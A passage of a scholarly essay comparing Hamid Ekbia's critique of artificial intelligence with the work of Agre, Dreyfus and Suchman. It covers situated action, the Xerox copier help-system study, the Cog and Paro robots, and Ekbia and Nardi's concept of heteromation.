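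Ekbia's table of revolutionary claims is too coarse for that. Pengi has no row in it and would be hard to fit in. Agre and Chapman wrote in 1987 that nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans, and asked only for a central role for improvisation. Chapman later went further in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, saying that plans are not necessary, or necessarily useful, in activity. The formula "has nothing to do with plans" would be close to Chapman's later claim but would misrepresent what he and Agre wrote in 1987.

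Ekbia departs from Agre most in his method. For Agre, critical technical practice was a way of doing technical work. Ekbia reverses the adjectives and describes a way of writing about that work, one that covers "both the formal-technical and conceptual-critical aspects of AI". Agre wanted to replace AI's picture of a mind planning inside the head with one of people interacting with familiar surroundings, whereas Ekbia aims not to favour any approach. He also gives more space to institutions and culture, which Agre deliberately played down in his book to make the inner logic of technical work stand out.

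Ekbia does not appear to offer a system of his own. His book's table of contents lists nine chapters on other people's systems and approaches, from an early problem-solving program to Copycat, and the list of figures names no program of his.

The objection from Dreyfus and Masís does not apply to Ekbia, since he never tries to turn philosophy into code. But Agre could show at least one case in which a philosophical idea led to a different kind of program. Ekbia can diagnose a project's troubles, but he has no comparable way to show that his diagnosis would help anyone build a better one. Masís's argument would also show in advance that some of AI's dreams are unrealisable, whereas Ekbia wants to find that out by examining what researchers have built.

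### Four ways of being inside

Ekbia is an insider by training. His doctorate was partly in computer science, and he thanks David Leake, of Indiana University, for starting him on the path to becoming a "real" AI person. The quotation marks are his, and they suggest he was not sure he had become one. He also came to AI already hoping to connect it with the humanities, so unlike Agre, he never had to escape from a purely technical way of reading.

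Ekbia's later job in a school of library and information science is weak evidence that he criticises AI from outside. Agre had moved out of computing and described himself as a social scientist by the time he published his essay, so judging critics by their current post would make Agre an outsider too.

Ekbia's method puts him only partly inside AI. He deals with how systems work, and his book has appendices on game-tree search and neural networks. He also wrote a 2003 paper with two colleagues on connectionist models of language learning. But Agre thought that nothing could replace the daily work of getting things to run, and that a critical technical practitioner needed one foot in design. He found Pengi's bird's-eye view by reflecting on a program he had helped to make. A critic who does not build depends largely on what builders publish, and Ekbia himself complains that their publications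 hide how little the models contain.

Agre also gives the best defence of Ekbia here. He thought AI should make room for criticism that does not come with a new program, because otherwise many valuable criticisms would never appear in print. Distance from the work also helps a critic. Agre needed several years to see what was wrong with his own programs, and Ekbia believes that researchers partly fall for the illusions they create.

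Ekbia's stated aim of contributing to AI is not enough to make him an insider, because he says Dreyfus and Suchman share that constructive purpose and he places both outside the field.

The claim is weakest when it comes to audience. The book has an appendix explaining minimax, the textbook method for choosing moves in a game, which an AI researcher would hardly need. Michael Palij, reviewing the book for *PsycCRITIQUES* in 2009, expected its readers to include lay people, researchers outside AI, and cognitive psychologists who had not kept up with the field. Ekbia had spoken about common sense at a regional AI conference in 2002, but he gave his talks "Once Again, Artificial Intelligence at A Crossroads" and "AI's Disparity Syndrome" to the Society for Social Studies of Science. Cambridge University Press counts 46 works that cite the book but does not sort them by field, so the figure cannot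 show how many AI researchers noticed it.

Agre at least addressed the field directly. He and Chapman spent years giving papers and talks meant to provoke AI researchers into reflection. He wrote his book for both technical and critical readers, predicting that he would "surely satisfy nobody". The Pengi paper drew many citations, but Agre thought this was partly because the US military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots at about the same time.

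## What did Ekbia learn from Dreyfus and Suchman, and why did he not stop there?

Ekbia lists both Dreyfus and Suchman as outsiders. Dreyfus sat on the committee for Suchman's doctoral thesis, which became her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. He had attacked AI's picture of the mind with philosophical arguments, while she watched people try to use a machine that engineers had based on that picture.

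### Dreyfus on skills and rules

Dreyfus mainly criticised AI built on symbols and rules. He argued, according to an essay in Boston Review (2024), that even the most routine tasks depend on tacit knowledge people absorb from their culture, and that nobody performs them by following fixed rules a programmer could write out.

A simple example is knowing how close to stand to someone in a conversation. People pick this up without instruction and adjust the distance for a stranger, a noisy room or a friend with a cold. A programmer could write a rule for each case, but every rule would have exceptions, and the program would need some grasp of the situation to select the right one. Rules for choosing between rules would have the same problem. Dreyfus thought that people first acquire the skill by living in a world with other people, and that any rules are a rough description of it afterwards.

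Ekbia places philosophical critics of AI on a scale, with Dreyfus less hostile than Searle. Searle's objection would stand however much a program's performance improved, whereas Dreyfus objected largely to a way of building programs, so researchers could respond by building them differently. Ekbia saw the two sides moving closer, since many AI researchers had come to agree with Dreyfus, and Dreyfus was willing to embrace parts of AI such as connectionism.

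The criticism influenced Terry Winograd, a Stanford specialist in programs that process language. According to Boston Review, he turned in the 1980s from imitating human intelligence to designing tools to help people use their own. He and Fernando Flores created the Coordinator, software in which employees labelled each message to a colleague as a request, a promise or an order, so that the recipient knew how to respond. His case fits Ekbia's view that the philosophers made the field of AI more self-aware, but it fits less well with convergence, since Winograd largely left AI.

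Ekbia seems to have adopted part of Dreyfus's critique. His prologue describes AI as the modern dream of "a mind detached from the body and the world", which is very close to the idea Dreyfus attacked. The link is an inference, because Ekbia cites other writers there. The dream he describes also includes "a science detached from power and politics", which goes beyond Dreyfus's concerns and anticipates Ekbia's later work.

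Unlike Dreyfus, Ekbia sets no limit on what machines can do. AI "may fail or it may succeed", he writes, and he wants to know what people can learn from it either way. When a program falls short, Dreyfus can cite it as evidence of a limit, while Ekbia treats it as evidence about people, including how easily a weak program impresses them. His position is harder to prove wrong than Dreyfus's, but less useful to anyone who wants to know what machines will be able to do.

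### Learned skills without a body

Dreyfus made a claim about rules, and his objection to Pengi showed that he also made one about bodies. Later developments have very different implications for the two claims.

Neural networks mostly support the claim about rules, since they learn from examples. The computer running a network does follow rules, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers, not for holding a conversation.

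In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They think this method reflects Dreyfus's account of intelligence as an activity that develops through coping with one's surroundings. In their view, the question is now how to make computers support human values, rather than what computers can or cannot do. The likeness to Dreyfus's account is only partial, because what counts as success usually depends on the designers, not on any needs of the program.

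The claim about bodies has fared much worse. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematics suits machines, because the problems come already stated and a computer can check a proof step by step. Software is harder for Dreyfus to explain, because programmers work from vague requests on code full of unwritten conventions, and systems without bodies have learned to do much of this work. Success in these fields doesn't show that a machine could run a kitchen, but Dreyfus's argument was about intelligence in general, not only manual work.

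Some critics still apply the argument to language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that these models will always produce some fluent falsehoods because they relate words only to other words. People understand events as part of a world with a past and a future, where things matter to them, while a model has only the traces that this understanding leaves in text. Their example is a request to explain how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. A model may provide an explanation because both names often appear near talk of astronomy, although Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo. The same model will often give the right dates if asked directly.

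Ackermann and Emanuilov admit that leading models are now less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to further training and to looking up facts, which they think hide the flaw without removing it, but a critic could say that about any improvement. They also stress that a model can only continue the text, but "Aristotle lived long before Galileo" also continues it. Their most useful idea is that errors should follow a pattern, appearing where an answer depends on time, causes or the practical use of things, and they propose benchmarks to test this. If models proved as reliable there as elsewhere, the argument would be much weaker.

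### What happened at the photocopier

Suchman's study began after customers complained that a large new Xerox photocopier was "too complicated", as she recalled in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). Xerox had advertised that users only had to press the green button. Suchman, then a doctoral student at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, persuaded her colleagues to install one there. Scientists and engineers had trouble with it too, so the cause was not a lack of technical sophistication.

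Her colleagues then designed an "expert help system" to guide people through each job. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1985), the thesis report behind the book, describes how it worked. Users answered questions about their originals and the copies they needed. The program matched the answers to a plan, a series of steps, and displayed instructions for carrying it out. The last instruction in each display called for an action the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, which brought up the next display. The program also checked the plan backwards from its final step so it could skip instructions for anything the user had already done.

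Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a task tell each other what they think is going on. The four columns of her transcripts record the users' actions that the machine could detect, everything else the users did and said, the machine's displays, and the designers' reasons for those displays.

In one session, two people wanted four copies of each page of a three-page document. On older copiers they would have placed the pages on the glass one at a time. This one needed all the pages in a feeder at once, but the users apparently did not consult the instructions for this and loaded only the first page. The copier detected paper in the feeder, which was all the program required, so the display showed the instruction to press Start, and the machine made four copies of that page.

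"So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the display. A person standing nearby would have realised that she had more pages to copy. The program could not hear her, and the display showed only that the copies were ready. She took out the first page and put in the second. For her this began the next round, but the program still required an empty feeder to finish the first job, so the display repeated the instruction to remove the original. She replied that she had removed it. They could not continue until somebody worked out what had gone wrong, and by then the mistake was several steps back.

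Suchman acknowledges that a designer could prevent this by having the program check for more than one page. But designers cannot anticipate every such misunderstanding. People talking face to face do not need to, because they notice misunderstandings and correct them as they go.

In 2007 Suchman thought her analysis applied equally to the newest conversational interfaces. That is harder to accept now, because an assistant that processes speech could use the question about "the first" to work out what the user had misunderstood. It would still have trouble with misunderstandings that nobody says aloud.

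### Plans, maps and the Eliza effect

Suchman uses the term situated action for what people do in response to other people and to circumstances they could not fully foresee. She illustrates it with two ways of sailing that anthropologists have described. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with a destination and responds to the wind, waves and stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks all purposeful action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have made a plan.

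Suchman, in *Plans and Situated Actions*, compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. In the same way, a plan can be vague because the person using it can see the situation and fill in the rest. AI researchers treated this vagueness as a defect and tried to remove it by adding detail. The copier's program had a detailed plan but could detect very little of the situation.

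Her report also helps explain the Eliza effect. She describes an experiment in which Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students still found advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more or had some deeper purpose. Suchman thinks this supports Weizenbaum's view that people who talked to DOCTOR, the psychotherapist version of ELIZA, supplied the intelligence in the conversation themselves.

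Ekbia's attribution fallacy involves much the same habit, though he treats it as a mistake that researchers should discourage. Suchman thinks people rely on it to understand one another, so they can hardly give it up. If she is right, the printed warnings that Ekbia wants would probably help less than he hopes.

### Is Suchman too far from the technical core?

Ekbia complains that science studies stand too far from AI's technical questions, and his complaint is partly practical. Scientists tend to take such studies as attacks on their whole enterprise, even when the studies criticize only part of it. Ekbia thinks scientists are more likely to listen to a critic who engages with the technical work in an informed way.

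The complaint does not fit Suchman's fieldwork well. She worked alongside the people who designed the help system, and explained how it stored its plans and chose each display. Her diagnosis is also technical, because it identifies what the program could detect and shows how a conversation fails when the program detects too little. As an intern at PARC, she also had to write for AI researchers. By her own account, the book became much better known in computing and cognitive science than in anthropology.

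Ekbia could answer that one help system is a narrow basis for judging AI. The system processed no language and learned nothing, so Suchman's study reveals little about the formal side of systems that do. Suchman also said that she did not aim to criticise the particular design, and her conclusion offers only general directions to a designer who wants an alternative. But Ekbia cannot fault her for that, because he offers no system of his own either.

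### From Cog to a robot seal

The builders of the robot Cog rejected much of what Dreyfus and Suchman had criticised. In his chapter on Cog, Ekbia follows Brian Cantwell Smith in listing four assumptions of classical AI: that cognition is abstract, so the body is irrelevant; that it belongs to a solitary mind; that reasoning is its model case; and that thinking is separate from perception and action. Ekbia writes that a robot that has a body and interacts with people "seemingly" breaks with all of this. The way he deflates the designers' vocabulary explains his caution. They hoped for a household robot that could be a pet, a baby, a servant and eventually a companion. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "The distinction between us and robots is going to disappear."

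In the 2007 edition of her book, Suchman turned to such "sociable machines". Instead of asking, as before, whether humans and machines are the same or different, she asks how people come to treat a machine as an agent on a particular occasion, how this affects their idea of a human being, and why they might want to resist it. In *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, Irani (2021) explains that Suchman saw a kind of enchantment in stories of automation that leave out the people who make the machines work, and called on scholars to demystify them.

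Ekbia's glosses show how little the robot contains, but Suchman's questions are more useful for explaining why it might still seem like a companion. Ekbia later moved closer to her approach. Irani describes his and Bonnie Nardi's account of Paro, a furry robot seal that its makers market as company for elderly people. In the care homes they discuss, Paro gave caregivers some respite from the demands of conversation, but residents engaged with it only when caregivers prompted them, so the apparent bond between resident and robot depended on the caregivers.

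### Who does the work and who gains

Paro is one of many cases in Ekbia's work with Nardi, who studied computing and its users at the University of California, Irvine. In *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014), Ekbia and Nardi describe a shift from automation, which aimed to keep people out of a process at nearly every point, to heteromation, which leaves users with tasks that the system cannot work without. Their book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017), defines heteromation as the extraction of economic value from cheap or free labour in computer networks.

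Irani picks out a case from Brazil, where "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices were supposed to bring banking and state services to people who lived far from cities. Customers needed help using them, so shop owners and internet café workers carried out their requests on the machines, made repairs and gave advice on other matters. The banks earned money from this work but gave the helpers no share of it. The helpers said they did it out of civic feeling and because they valued their relationships with the customers.

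Irani compares these helpers to the secretaries in Suchman's work, who get a job done when the system and the manager's instructions are inadequate. Suchman had shown that people must fill the gap between instructions and a situation. Ekbia and Nardi also ask who pays people for this work, a question that goes beyond Dreyfus too. Boston Review faults Dreyfus for never challenging AI's preoccupation with achieving goals, and criticism that leaves the goals unexamined would not lead him to ask whose they are.

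Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, call the debate over whether AI will replace people a "false battle". They argue that people already work alongside machines for little or no pay, and cite workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who earned about two dollars an hour. But a year later Ekbia and Nardi (2018), in *From Form to Content*, warned that Uber planned to replace its drivers with automated vehicles and that millions of drivers of all kinds might lose their livelihoods. The debate was evidently at least partly about a real threat, and that threat looks more serious now that AI does much more skilled work.

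The concept is also very broad. It covers Mechanical Turk workers who need the money for basic expenses, shoppers who scan their own groceries and people who write restaurant reviews for pleasure. Companies gain from all three groups, but the harm to the Mechanical Turk workers is much clearer. Irani also objects that the book neglects research on how gender and race affect whose work people expect to get for nothing, and that its proposals for reform dismiss indigenous movements that have fought for control of technology.

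Ekbia kept his earlier interests when he took up economics. The 2018 article still quotes Hofstadter, on how form shades into content, to explain why algorithms can now handle tasks that once seemed to need a human mind. The authors accept that algorithms are not inherently harmful and work well in fields such as drug discovery, but they want to know why so many actual uses leave workers worse off.

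Since 2022 Ekbia has pursued such questions as director of Syracuse University's Autonomous Systems Policy Institute. He also founded the Academic Alliance for AI Policy, which in 2024 testified in favour of a Massachusetts bill against AI interference in elections. He still complains about language, arguing that people use "AI" as an umbrella term for a set of related technologies. In *Artificial Dreams* he blamed the confusion mainly on researchers. He now describes a cycle in which governments, businesses, courts and the media act on misconceptions about AI, and the results add to the confusion.
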